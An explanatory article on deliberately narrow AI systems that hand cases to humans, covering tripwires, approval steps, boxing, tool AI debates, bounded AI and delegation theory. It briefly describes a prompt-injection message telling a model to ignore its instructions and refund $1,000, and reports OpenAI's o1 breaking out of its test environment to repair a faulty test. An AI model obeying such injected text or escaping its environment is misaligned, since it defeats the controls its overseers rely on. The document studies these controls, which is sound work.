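# Deliberately narrow AI systems with human escalation: how the design works, why it is used and what can be proved about it

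## The design: a limited system, a tripwire and a human to turn to

A deliberately narrow AI system with human escalation handles a limited range of cases by itself and passes the rest to a person. Its designers decide in advance what it may do without asking. They usually let it read far more than it may change, and they add a test to identify the cases it must not settle alone. Customer-service software and coding assistants often use this design. The idea goes back at least to proposals from the early 2010s for keeping very capable AI systems under control.

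### Two refund claims

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer its customers. The system can read all of a customer's orders, payments, delivery records, past complaints and past conversations. It can write to the customer and refund up to $100 on a claim. Larger claims and claims that look odd go to a member of staff. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a handbook for product teams, gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools). It also lists large refunds among the actions that need human oversight.

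A customer writes that a $38 kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The system looks up the order and finds that the courier delivered it two days ago and that the customer has made one earlier return in four years. The shop's policy covers damage reported within thirty days. The sum is under the limit and nothing in the history is unusual, so the system calls the refund function, records the reason and tells the customer the money is on its way. No employee sees the claim unless someone later reviews the log.

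Another customer asks for $85 back for headphones, saying the box was empty. This amount is also under the limit, and a system given only the message and the price would pay. But the customer's history shows three other empty-box claims in six weeks, all for less than $100. This triggers a check, so the system does not call the refund function. It tells the customer that a colleague will look into the claim, and it sends an employee a short file with the claim, the four deliveries, the reason for the handover and the decision it needs from her. She may know something the records do not show, such as that the courier has just caught a thief at its depot. She pays, refuses or asks for more evidence, and the system carries out her decision. The system would also have sent her a claim for a $640 camera, because of the amount alone.

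### The parts and the parties

The design has four parts. The *action set* is everything the system is able and permitted to do without asking, which here means writing messages, opening a file for a colleague and refunding up to $100. *Open perception* means letting the system observe far more than it may act on, such as the customer's history in the shop example. A *tripwire* is a test that stops the system, or hands over the case, when a stated condition holds. *Escalation* means passing a case to a human, who decides it. Sending an employee a copy of the claim after the money has been paid is not escalation, because it is too late for the employee to decide. Together these parts define the system's *remit*, the tasks and cases that its designers want it to handle alone.

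In its practical guide, OpenAI similarly separates data tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which change something. It advises developers to rate every tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can only read or also write, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Looking up the order history would presumably rate lower than issuing a refund.

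Economists call someone who makes a decision on another party's behalf the *agent*, and the party they act for the *principal*. John Danaher, in an article for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), illustrates a problem with this arrangement using a house hunt. A buyer with no time to view houses hires somebody to look and negotiate. The buyer cannot tell how many houses that person visited, and that person wants the fee but will not have to live in the house. The problem arises because the agent wants something slightly different from what the principal wants, and knows things the principal does not.

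In the refund example, the shop is the principal and the support system is the agent. The *bias* is the gap between the action the agent prefers and the one the principal prefers, and it doesn't imply malice or prejudice. If the developers trained the system on customer-satisfaction scores, it might prefer to refund $60 where the shop, knowing all the facts, would refund $45. The bias would then be $15.

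### Unable, or not permitted

A system can be narrow because it lacks an ability or because it lacks permission. A program that only sorts incoming mail under "refund", "delivery" and "other" cannot negotiate with a customer, no matter what access it has. The shop's language model could negotiate, draft a contract or fill in a refund of $5,000, but the payment software would reject that amount.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, point out that a model that reasons well may have no authority to act, and a weak model may hold broad credentials. They treat a working system as a combination of the model, the environment it acts in, the person or institution that delegates authority to it, and the "harness", the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory, credentials and approval steps. Ability sits mostly in the model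 and permission mostly in the harness. They also distinguish the people an action affects from the party that delegates authority. This distinction matters in the refund example, where the customer bears the consequences of a wrong decision but is not the principal.

The distinction determines how a limit can fail. Giving the system a password it should not have won't supply a missing ability, but switching to a better model may, even if nobody meant to widen the system's remit. A missing permission survives the change of model, but depends on what enforces it. If the shop sets a $100 refund limit only in the model's instructions, while the payment function accepts any amount, the limit holds only as long as the model follows its instructions. OpenAI's practical guide gives the example of a message that tells the model to ignore everything it has been told and refund $1,000.

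A structured tool call allows firmer control. As Zhu and Cai describe it, the call names an operation and its arguments, so the service that receives it can identify the caller, check the values and record the request. The $100 limit belongs in that check, outside the model. Most current versions of the design are narrow in what they are permitted to do, because they use general models.

### The escalation rule

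Haggai Roitman's textbook gives a compact form of the rule that tells a system when to hand over. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, has the system escalate an action *a* if any of three conditions holds:

$$\hat{p}(a) < \tau \quad\text{or}\quad a \in A_{\text{irreversible}} \quad\text{or}\quad c(a) > B$$

Here $\hat{p}(a)$ is the estimated probability that the action will succeed, and τ is the lowest probability at which the system may go ahead. $A_{\text{irreversible}}$ is a list of actions that nobody can undo, $c(a)$ is the cost of the action, and $B$ is the amount the system may spend without approval. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) shows that τ follows from the cost of a person's time and the cost of a mistake.

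If τ is 0.9 and $B$ is $100, the kettle claim passes, with an estimate of 0.97 that a refund is right. The headphones claim fails on the estimate, which the three earlier claims have pulled down to, say, 0.6. The camera claim fails on cost even if the estimate is 0.99. Failing one test is enough, so no amount of confidence gets a $640 refund past the limit. Only the probability test relies on the system's estimate of its own chance of being right, so the other two tests still constrain a badly overconfident system.

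The formula leaves some choices to the shop. Refunds are hard to recover, but if the shop put them on the irreversible list, every claim would go to staff and the system would have little left to do. In practice, the shop therefore has to treat $100 as a loss it can bear. It also has to decide whether the limit applies to each claim or to the total. With only a cap on each claim, a thousand wrongly paid claims of $85 would cost the shop $85,000, so a careful shop would also cap the running total.

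Other versions of the rule keep the tests for confidence and irreversibility but replace the budget. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a proposed protocol through which AI agents contact people, adds a trigger for a system that gets stuck in a loop or uses up its allowed number of steps. OpenAI's practical guide has a similar trigger for an agent that still cannot work out what the customer wants after several attempts. In A2H, the agent sends the human a packet with the reason for the request, the context and the input the system needs. The request takes one of a few standard forms, such as a yes-or-no permission or a choice between options.

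Liang and colleagues describe a simulated case in which an agent has to repair a memory leak in a shop's checkout service. The agent finds two configuration files and cannot tell which is in use. Because its confidence is below 0.8, it sends an engineer a message with two buttons, and he picks the production file. The agent applies the repair but has to stop again before restarting the production system, because a restart is on the list of actions that require approval even when the agent is confident. One simulated case is not enough to estimate how often such an agent would ask needlessly or fail to ask, and the paper gives no such counts.

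Even a system that never contacts a person applies a rule of this kind, with the threshold set at zero. *Act or Escalate?* treats each tool call or reply as an implicit decision to go ahead instead of asking.

### Tripwires in current software

Programmers use the word "tripwire" in their work. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, includes checks called guardrails, and the documentation page *Guardrails* explains how they work. An input guardrail receives the same message as the agent and runs a function, which may itself call a small, cheap model. The function returns a result with a true-or-false field named `tripwireTriggered`. If the field is true, the toolkit throws an error and the run halts. OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a page on a related software library, calls tripwires the "core mechanism" for enforcing safety policies. They block execution by default there too, but a developer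 can suppress them and handle violations another way.

The sample tripwires are modest. One keeps a customer-support agent from doing a user's maths homework, and another, in the practical guide, fires when a customer hints at cancelling a subscription. The code printed in *Guardrails* has the homework condition the wrong way round. The field becomes true when the message is *not* homework, so an algebra question would pass and a question about a late parcel would stop the run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, another page of the toolkit's documentation, has the condition right. A tripwire is ordinary software, so somebody has to test it on the cases it should let through as well as on those it should stop.

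Timing matters more for a shop that pays out money. By default, the input check runs alongside the agent to save time, and OpenAI warns that the model may already have used its tools when the tripwire fires. By then, the shop may have paid the refund. The developer can make the check finish before the agent starts, or attach it to the refund tool so that it runs before every call. OpenAI recommends putting checks next to the tool that causes the side effect, because input guardrails cover only the first agent in a chain and output guardrails cover only the one that produces the final answer.

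The toolkit has a separate approval feature for bringing in a human, which halting a run does not do by itself. A developer marks a tool, for example one that cancels orders, as needing approval. When the model calls it, the run records an interruption instead of executing the call and returns a saved state. A person approves or rejects the call, and the same run continues from where it stopped, hours later if necessary. An automatic policy may also make the decision, in which case the feature acts as another tripwire and nothing is escalated to a human. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises that the system should "fail closed", meaning that the action does not go ahead if the reviewer is unavailable or takes too long. A shop that adopted the same principle would leave a claim unpaid until it received an answer, so the customer might have to wait.

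### Oracles, boxes and stunting

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an extreme relative of the design in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Their "Oracle AI" does not act in the world except by answering questions, so in effect every case ends with a person deciding what to do with the answer. The paper finds considerable challenges even in so narrow a system. Armstrong and O'Rorke returned to the same restriction in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) as a way to restrain an AI that might be dangerous. Proposals called Tool AI and Bounded AI belong to the same family.

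Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classed measures like these as capability control, meaning methods that limit what an AI can do rather than shape its goals. He had in mind systems much more intelligent than their makers. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists the main methods as boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires. Boxing minimizes contact between the AI and the outside world. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Stunting restricts its abilities, for instance through slow hardware, little memory or limited data.

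Bostrom's tripwires are more drastic than the shop's. In the IEET article, Danaher describes detectors for attempts to break out of the box, suddenly growing abilities and suspicious changes in the AI's internal processing. If any of them went off, the developers would shut the project down. The refund tripwire hands one claim to a human while the rest of the business carries on. Bostrom worries that people who keep running into a tripwire may lose patience and weaken it, which applies to both kinds.

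Stunting also differs from the refund design in that it may limit the AI's information as well as its ability. Bostrom considers an AI allowed to process only facts about peptide chemistry. He doubts this limit would contain a very intelligent system for long, since it might infer a great deal from data that look harmless. He also sees a general dilemma in stunting, because too much makes the AI just another unintelligent program and too little lets it overcome the handicap.

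Danaher divides an AI into a sensor that takes in information, a processor, and an actuator through which it acts. Boxing can restrict the sensor as well as the actuator, and stunting can limit the processor. The shop mainly restricts the actuator. This helped in the headphones case, because the tripwire was triggered by a history that a system without access to the records could not have read. But the same records let the system know more than the employee who supervises it, and the economists' problem began with an agent that knows more than its principal. The shop could hide part of the history, lower the $100 limit, or both. Is there a formal reason to limit action but not perception?

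## Why a narrow remit seems safe, and how far the argument holds

Whether to limit what a system does or what it sees matters only if such limits make it safer. Four beliefs support the view that they do: that a system which only gives advice can do little harm, that a system can be very useful without being dangerously powerful, that danger requires a particular combination of properties, and that a system with a small job can be safe enough even if its goals are slightly wrong. Any of these could be false, and each has met objections.

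### A system that only advises can do little harm

The best-known defence of this claim is in Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and wrote the piece to explain why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of very capable AI.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the driver the best one, which she can follow, change or ignore. Such a program calculates which action would do best on some measure, given its data, and then summarizes the calculation for a person. An "agent", in his sense, makes the same calculation but then executes the action. He thought programmers could nearly always separate calculating from executing, and so could have the program report its results instead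 of acting on them. He called such a program a "tool", and thought that even an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this debate meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people, could run as one.

Karnofsky was comparing tools with the Singularity Institute's plan, which was to work out goals that a powerful AI could safely pursue by itself. He put the chance of disaster under that plan above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for the goals, because nobody could test the theory before relying on it. With a tool, people could inspect its reasoning and experiment first. He also saw no reason to expect a tool to trick anyone, since it has no goals of its own.

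The idea of a tool AI goes back to a conversation between Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011). In it, Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute, also asked for research on hidden tripwires that would shut down a misbehaving AGI, though a tool as Karnofsky imagined it would hardly need one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that "just make suggestions" sounds simple in English, but a programmer has to specify what makes one suggestion better than another. Suppose a program that only prints text selects the explanation that leaves the user with the most accurate expectations. In a case Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that he will certainly die soon, he kills himself in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the program instead selects whatever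 explanation leads to the best outcome by its own measure, it may tell the user something false.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the advice. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full justification is a search through billions of move sequences. If a planning program proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no biologist can verify by thought alone that the protein will fold as predicted. A program able to outplan humanity would also need formidable abilities. People took decades to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, and a machine that did better would have to do original computer science. Yudkowsky thought the inside of such a tool would look much like that of an agent.

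Even Google Maps affects the world when drivers follow it. Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that route-finding programs have changed traffic patterns, and that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere accuse them of worsening congestion. *Tools want to become agents* adds that when someone asks an AI for the best plan, the best plan may be to let the AI act, because it is an unusually powerful resource that the person already has.

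Karnofsky had anticipated part of this. A tool would treat its data as fixed, and if it needed more, it would explain what data to collect and why. Once experience had shown that particular steps worked, people could let the tool carry them out without review. A shop could widen the remit of its refund system in the same way.

Karnofsky later became less confident. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarizes a longer Open Philanthropy document that gives his reasons, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He thought reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Modern neural networks also seemed to rule out the transparency he had counted on. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk that they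 would prove infeasible.

Current software still uses his two steps in its tool calls and approvals, which let programmers separate calculating from executing without understanding the model. This separation doesn't help when the output is a message to a customer, because producing the text is nearly the same as affecting the customer.

If the shop's system only recommended refunds, an employee could check the claim for the $38 kettle in a minute, and a mistake would cost $38. The idea that advice is harmless is plausible in this case because checking is quick and the stakes are low. The idea fails when nobody can check the advice or when people have stopped checking it. It is hard to say how much protection a person's approval adds in cases between these. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought about the question a lot and had not made much progress on a precise answer.

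### A system can be very useful without being dangerously powerful

Bounded AI, a 2025 proposal, lets a system act as well as advise, but only within a particular domain. The system's designers keep its abilities low wherever higher ones would let it cause a catastrophe.

An AI system can be described as a point in a space with one axis for each ability, such as chemistry, programming or persuasion. Some combinations of abilities would let a system do unlimited damage that nobody could stop. More modest combinations would already deliver many of the benefits people hope for from superintelligence. The proposal's central conjecture is that a "Goldilocks zone" lies between these two thresholds, where systems are useful enough but not catastrophic. Such systems would have uneven abilities. For example, one could design drugs far better than any chemist while having almost no knowledge of politics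 or how to persuade people.

AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example of the kind of system proposed. It removes a bottleneck in biology and is in no position to take over anything. It also needed little computation, about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's by the estimate in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). AlphaFold shows that a system can be useful without being able to take over, but one example doesn't show that such systems could do most of the work people want done.

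Limiting a system's effects is useful partly because it makes the system easier to interrupt. Under the proposal, designers state how far the effects can go inside and outside the system's domain, and how reliably people can stop them in each. Designers need stronger assurance that someone can intervene when the possible effects are larger or the limits are less certain. The proposal's proponents expect that if a system is somewhat too capable for its limits alone to keep it safe, it will usually still be weak enough for people to stop, which gives a margin of error. This margin exists only if harmful effects become noticeable before they become unacceptable, and people who notice them can still prevent further harm.

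A refund system meets both conditions if someone checks the totals each evening. Wrong payments show up as money leaving the account, and the shop can stop the payments. A system that gave slightly bad medical advice to thousands of patients might fail the first condition, because each case would look like ordinary illness.

Designers must also understand a domain well to limit what a system can do in it. The proposal therefore excludes domains that combine large risks with poor understanding, including AI safety research. A bounded system might still help with parts of that research that people can check. In some high-risk domains, the useful abilities are also hard to separate from the harmful ones. The proposal's examples include self-driving cars, medical research, psychotherapy and software on which lives depend. These are some of the most valuable uses of AI, so the zone may be narrowest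 for the uses people most want.

The conjecture's proponents cited gaps in the abilities of models at the time as evidence. OpenAI's o1, for instance, answered doctoral-level science questions but failed to play noughts and crosses optimally. This evidence is weak because nobody had designed the gaps and later training could close them. The proponents were unsure how long such limitations would last. They also recognized that the software around a model can expand or limit what it achieves, and that restrictions added after training hold only if the model can't get around them.

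Critics answer that other people will build unbounded systems anyway. As progress continued, many groups could soon make a dangerous system whether or not a safe one was on sale. One reply is that if bounded systems delivered most of the profit, fewer companies and governments might think a race worth its risks. Another is that a bounded system might help prevent others from building dangerous ones, but a system strong enough for that could hardly stay far below the upper threshold. The objection is serious for anyone who expects Bounded AI to protect the world, but not for a shop that wants its own system to do no great harm, since a competitor's recklessness doesn't weaken the shop's $100 limit.

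### Danger takes autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre, a physics professor, draws the boundary using three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He wants governments to prevent, at least for now, the development of systems that have all three at or above the level of the best humans. He calls everything short of that combination Tool AI. His use of the term is broader than Karnofsky's because it includes some systems that act on their own.

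Aguirre is least concerned about systems with only one of the three properties. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable at one thing. Systems with two of the properties have more uses and need much more careful management. Aguirre would write this scheme into law. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable for harm without proof of fault. They could avoid it by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they had sufficient guarantees of control. He defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of failure with a reason to believe it.

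Serious harm does not require all three properties, and Aguirre does not claim that it does. He would regulate an expert system for virology more strictly even if it were narrow and passive, because a person could misuse it. Narrow autonomous systems can do damage through speed alone. Gwern mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, where people could not easily find a fault and intervene before the losses mounted. A more defensible claim is that a machine lacking one of the properties could not take control from the people who run it.

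That version depends on limiting one property while increasing the others, which Aguirre concedes in a footnote is hard. Increasing any one of them a lot tends to increase the other two, and somebody could probably turn a very general and capable system into an autonomous one fairly easily. He suggests training models that plan poorly or that avoid questions about what to do. A narrow remit may also require a fairly general system. Driving is nominally a narrow task, but, as he notes, a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough for public roads.

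The shop's refund system is in this position. Its model is general and capable, and only the system's permissions keep its autonomy low. Of the three properties, autonomy is the easiest to restore. A manager can raise the refund limit in an afternoon, whereas making a small model more intelligent takes a large training run.

### A narrow remit tolerates imperfect goals

A shop can afford a refund system whose bias toward pleasing customers costs it $15 a claim. If the system controlled the whole budget, the same bias could ruin the shop. This suggests that a principal can accept a bias in a small job that she could not accept in a large one.

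*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) formally models when a principal should delegate decisions to an agent. Both assign probabilities to the possible states of the world and choose the option with the highest expected payoff. The principal may be uncertain about the agent's beliefs, its values or both, whereas classic economic models of delegation assume that she knows the agent's bias.

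Take first an agent that shares her values and differs only in its beliefs. The principal *values* the agent if, for every decision problem whatsoever, she expects to do at least as well by letting it choose as by taking any option herself. She *totally trusts* it if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t] \ge t$$

for every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$. Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the principal's expectation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the agent's. If a shop manager learns that the system expects a customer to spend at least $200 next year, she must then expect at least $200 too, and the same must hold for every other forecast it could make. Theorem 3.2, a result that Kevin Dorst and others proved in 2021, states that she values the agent if and only if she totally trusts it.

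One half of the theorem is that a single forecast the manager distrusts is enough to produce a decision she should keep. Suppose trust fails for the $200 forecast, so that when the system forecasts at least $200, the manager expects only $150. Let the system choose between a sure $200 and whatever the customer will spend. It takes the customer's spending whenever its forecast is above $200, and in those cases the manager expects $50 less than the sure amount, so she would do better to take the sure $200 herself.

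An agent can earn total trust without being certain. In an example from the paper, the principal thinks two states are equally likely. The agent gives the first state a probability of 80% when it is true, and the second a probability of 90% when it is true. On an even bet of $1 about which state holds, the agent therefore always picks the right side. The principal gains $1 if she delegates the bet, whereas her expected payoff from choosing for herself is zero.

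Theorem 3.4 lets the agent's values differ as well. The principal values the agent if and only if, for any two acts $a$ and $b$ and every state $\omega$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}(u(a)\mid[\omega]) > \mathbb{E}_{\pi}(u(b)\mid[\omega]) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega}(V_{\omega}(a)) > \mathbb{E}_{\omega}(V_{\omega}(b))$$

Here $u$ is the principal's utility function, $V_{\omega}$ is the agent's in state $\omega$, and $[\omega]$ is full knowledge of what the agent believes and values in that state. If the principal prefers $a$ to $b$ given that knowledge, the agent must too. The theorem also requires them to agree, except in ties, on which of two events is more probable. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that delegating every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment.

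The proof relies on an assumption called richness. For any two acts and any event, there must be a third act that has the same outcome as the first if the event occurs and the same outcome as the second if it doesn't. Suppose the system and the shop disagree only about refunds for damaged headphones. Richness then guarantees that there are two possible refund policies that differ only for damaged headphones. Given that choice, the system picks the policy the shop likes less, so the shop would have done better to choose for itself. Such a choice exists for any disagreement, however rare.

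A narrow remit can leave those decisions out. In the paper's main illustration, the principal will only ever face one kind of bet, which costs $x$ dollars and pays $1 if it rains. She gives rain a probability of 0.5. The agent shares her values and will forecast either 0.6 or 0.4, but she thinks it is badly underconfident. She is sure that it will rain if the forecast is 0.6 and stay dry if it is 0.4.

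At a price between 40 and 60 cents, the agent buys the bet exactly when it is going to rain, which the principal could not do alone. It always buys below 40 cents and never buys above 60 cents, as she would have. So she cannot expect to lose by delegating, whatever the price turns out to be.

The agent and the principal still disagree. At 90 cents the agent refuses the bet even when its forecast is 0.6, whereas the principal, on hearing that forecast, would buy and expect a profit of 10 cents. She loses nothing by the agent's refusal compared with deciding alone, because without the forecast she would have refused too. She would lose something if she could also be offered a bet that is void unless the forecast is 0.6. At 90 cents she would accept that bet, with an expected gain of 5 cents, but the agent would refuse it. A remit confined to plain rain bets excludes bets like this one, which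 richness would include.

Since the agent in this example shares the principal's values, the example doesn't show that a narrow remit is safe when the agent has the wrong goals. Suppose the agent also gets 5 cents' worth of pleasure from every bet. It now pays up to 65 cents when its forecast is 0.6 and up to 45 cents when it is 0.4. The principal still cannot expect to lose by delegating, because she would also have bought at any price below 45 cents. She can expect to lose once the pleasure is worth more than 10 cents. If it is worth 15 cents, for example, the agent pays 52 cents for a bet whatever it forecasts, and she expects to lose 2 cents on a bet she would have refused. The narrow remit therefore protects her only if the agent's bias is below a limit, which depends on how much better informed the agent is.

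The model assumes rational agents with stable values, and Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems based on neural networks may not fit this description. They reply that if universal delegation demands so much even when both parties are rational and transparent, an opaque system can only make matters harder. This defends the negative result but not the case for narrow delegation, which requires the principal to know roughly how the agent's forecasts relate to the truth and that the agent will face only rain bets. A shop can learn the first from past refunds, but the second is harder to know because customers decide what they write to the shop about.

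Delegating can also change which decisions come up. Herrmann and colleagues call the range of acts and problems open to an agent its *reach*. An AI system may have options that a person lacks, such as sophisticated manipulation, and may get into situations a person would never face, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. The principal must then compare how well she would handle the problems she would face with how well the agent would handle the different problems it would face.

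The paper shows the effect with sealed boxes. Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box if its average content isn't negative. Alice has access to three boxes, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob has access to these and two more, one worth 2.5 on average and one that always contains 5. If each encounters their own boxes equally often, Alice averages about 0.67 per box and Bob 1.90. The paper uses a more elaborate score, which also counts missed gains as errors, and Bob still ranks higher. Alice should let Bob choose, even if he charges her a fee of 1 each time. She should delegate even to somebody who tries to harm her, provided that his worst option is better than her best.

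Reach can also be a reason not to delegate, even to an agent that the principal totally trusts on any given problem. The principal should keep the decision if delegating leads to much worse problems. So a shop can't decide whether to let its refund system negotiate with couriers just by knowing that the system has a small bias. Negotiating might get the shop better prices or commit it to contracts it can't get out of, and the $100 limit rules out both.

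When designers shrink the action set, they reduce the harm a wrong preference can do, but they also give up any good options they exclude. To work out from the model which effect is larger, someone has to supply the probabilities. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning them by delegating repeatedly and watching the results, but add that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise. The method suits refunds much better than decisions a company makes only once.

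### The competition from less restricted systems

Even if all of these arguments are sound, restricted systems could disappear if people who use unrestricted ones do better. Gwern argues that those people will do better, because agents get more done than tools and end up more intelligent.

The first reason is speed. If a person accounts for half the time it takes to reach a trading decision, no improvement in the algorithm can make the whole process more than twice as fast. As the algorithm gets faster, the person causes a larger share of the delay, so there is more to gain by removing them. Yudkowsky had made a similar point against Karnofsky. He observed that most software already acts without human approval, because human advice usually takes too much effort to get or adds too little. For example, a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's input.

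The person may also stop adding anything. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which humans and computers play as a team. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the humans mainly picked among moves the computers suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a mouse slip, increasingly decided games, and humans contributed largely by preparing openings. Every chess game has a clear result, so teams could see when the human had become a burden. A shop would find it harder to tell whether its employee's decisions on unusual refunds were still better than the system's.

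Gwern's second reason is that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose what to compute and what to observe. Many neural networks already concentrate their computation on the parts of an input that matter most. A learning system can pick the examples it will learn most from, and a medical trial that adapts to its early results can often stop after enrolling a fraction of the planned patients. Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can decline to act and behave like a tool wherever acting doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back, and enough time for its experiments to improve its results. It also leaves out any harm those experiments do to other people while the agent is learning.

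Much of this second argument is compatible with a narrow remit. A system doesn't need the power to spend money to choose which records to read or how long to work on a problem. The refund system can look up three earlier deliveries because the first one seemed odd, without any change to its refund limit. Gwern's point is a strong objection to tools that must answer from whatever data a person gives them. It applies to a system with wide access to information and few permissions only where learning requires acting on the world, such as by sending customers different offers to see which they prefer.

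The argument about speed is harder to avoid, though it counts much less against a design with escalation than against a pure tool. Suppose the shop's system needs 10 seconds for a claim and an employee needs 10 minutes. If she approves every claim, each takes 610 seconds. If the system escalates one claim in twenty, a claim takes 40 seconds on average. Her work still accounts for three-quarters of that time, and a competitor that never escalates needs only 10 seconds, so the shop will always have a reason to escalate less. Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to persist.

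Developers have since moved in the direction Gwern predicted. Aguirre reported in March 2025 that the major AI companies were putting vast resources into autonomy and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, says the commercial reason is that users want agents. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its makers intended. It notes that OpenAI's o1 once broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. By 2026, OpenAI's toolkit, the A2H protocol and the systems in Zhu and Cai's review all involved models that act through software tools.

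Yet the toolkit and the protocol also contain approval steps. Developers have largely stopped limiting systems to giving advice, but they still restrict particular actions. A company under competitive pressure can loosen these restrictions one at a time, by raising a refund limit or dropping the approval requirement for an action, without deciding to build an unrestricted system.

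## Limiting what the system can do

Designers can narrow a system by leaving out an ability, by withholding permission to use an ability it has, or by training it to stay within its scope. This trained behavior can disappear in the next version of the model without anyone deciding to remove it.

### Removing the ability

A shop that wanted a program with no abilities beyond refunds could train a small model on old refund claims alone. It could also prune a large general model, which means deleting the parts it doesn't need for handling refunds. Or it could train a general model on text with the unwanted subjects filtered out.

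In *On the creation of narrow AI*, a study of small specialized models, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that a network sometimes cannot learn a narrow skill well from examples of that skill alone. In their artificial task, a network reads a string of ones and zeros and has to work out whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count. Simple problems depend on a few positions, and harder ones combine several simple problems. A network trained on both kinds learns the harder ones much faster than a network trained only on the harder ones.

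Counting the possible sets of relevant positions suggests why. If the string has 64 positions and each simple problem depends on three of them, there are 41,664 possible sets. A problem that combines four simple ones that share no positions depends on 12, which gives about 3.3 trillion possible sets. A network doesn't try the sets one by one, but training gets harder in a similar way as the number of relevant positions grows. A network that has already learned the four simple problems only has to combine their answers.

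A model trained only on refund claims might have the same trouble learning to spot a contradiction in a customer's story, because it would first need to know something about dates, parcels and how annoyed customers write. Broad training would supply this knowledge, along with much that the shop doesn't want. The artificial task shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is in real work. AlphaFold, for example, learned to predict the shapes of proteins without broad training on text.

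Pruning starts with a broadly trained model. Engineers estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the wanted task, delete the parts that contribute least, and usually retrain what is left. Michaud and colleagues found that skills often aren't confined to separate parts of the network, which makes it hard to remove one without affecting another. Ordinary training rewards right answers but does nothing to keep skills separate. The same neurons may help a model follow a customer's story about a lost parcel and make up a story of its own. Engineers must then either damage the useful skill by deleting those neurons or leave some of the unwanted skill in place.

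Michaud and colleagues also tried to make skills easier to separate by adding a penalty during training. A standard penalty for this purpose, the group lasso, makes the network minimize

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{g} \lVert \theta_g \rVert_2$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the network's error on the wanted task, $\theta_g$ is the list of weights belonging to one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every neuron adds to the penalty unless all its weights are zero, so neurons that do little for the task shrink towards zero and engineers can remove them. The network also tends to lose skills that no longer help with the task. In the paper's experiments, pruning could do better than distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. But a smaller model may still have the abilities that were supposed to be removed, so someone has to test for them.

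Filtering the training text keeps a network from learning a subject in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They filtered it out of the training text and trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A keyword search, which takes little computation, picked out suspicious documents and passed them to a trained classifier. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

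The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back through further training, which anyone who downloads an open model can do. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. They outperformed existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training, by more than a factor of ten. It seems to be harder to teach a model knowledge it never had than to recover knowledge it was trained to hide.

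Yet the filtered models could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it with the question, as a search tool would. A system with open perception may find such information by itself. Filtering also works only if a classifier can recognize the documents to remove. Papers about dangerous viruses have a distinctive vocabulary, but a model can learn to persuade people from novels, advertisements and court records. Removing all of these would leave little text for teaching the model English.

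### Withholding permission

The usual advice on permissions is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This principle of *least privilege* limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to investigate if somebody misuses a privilege.

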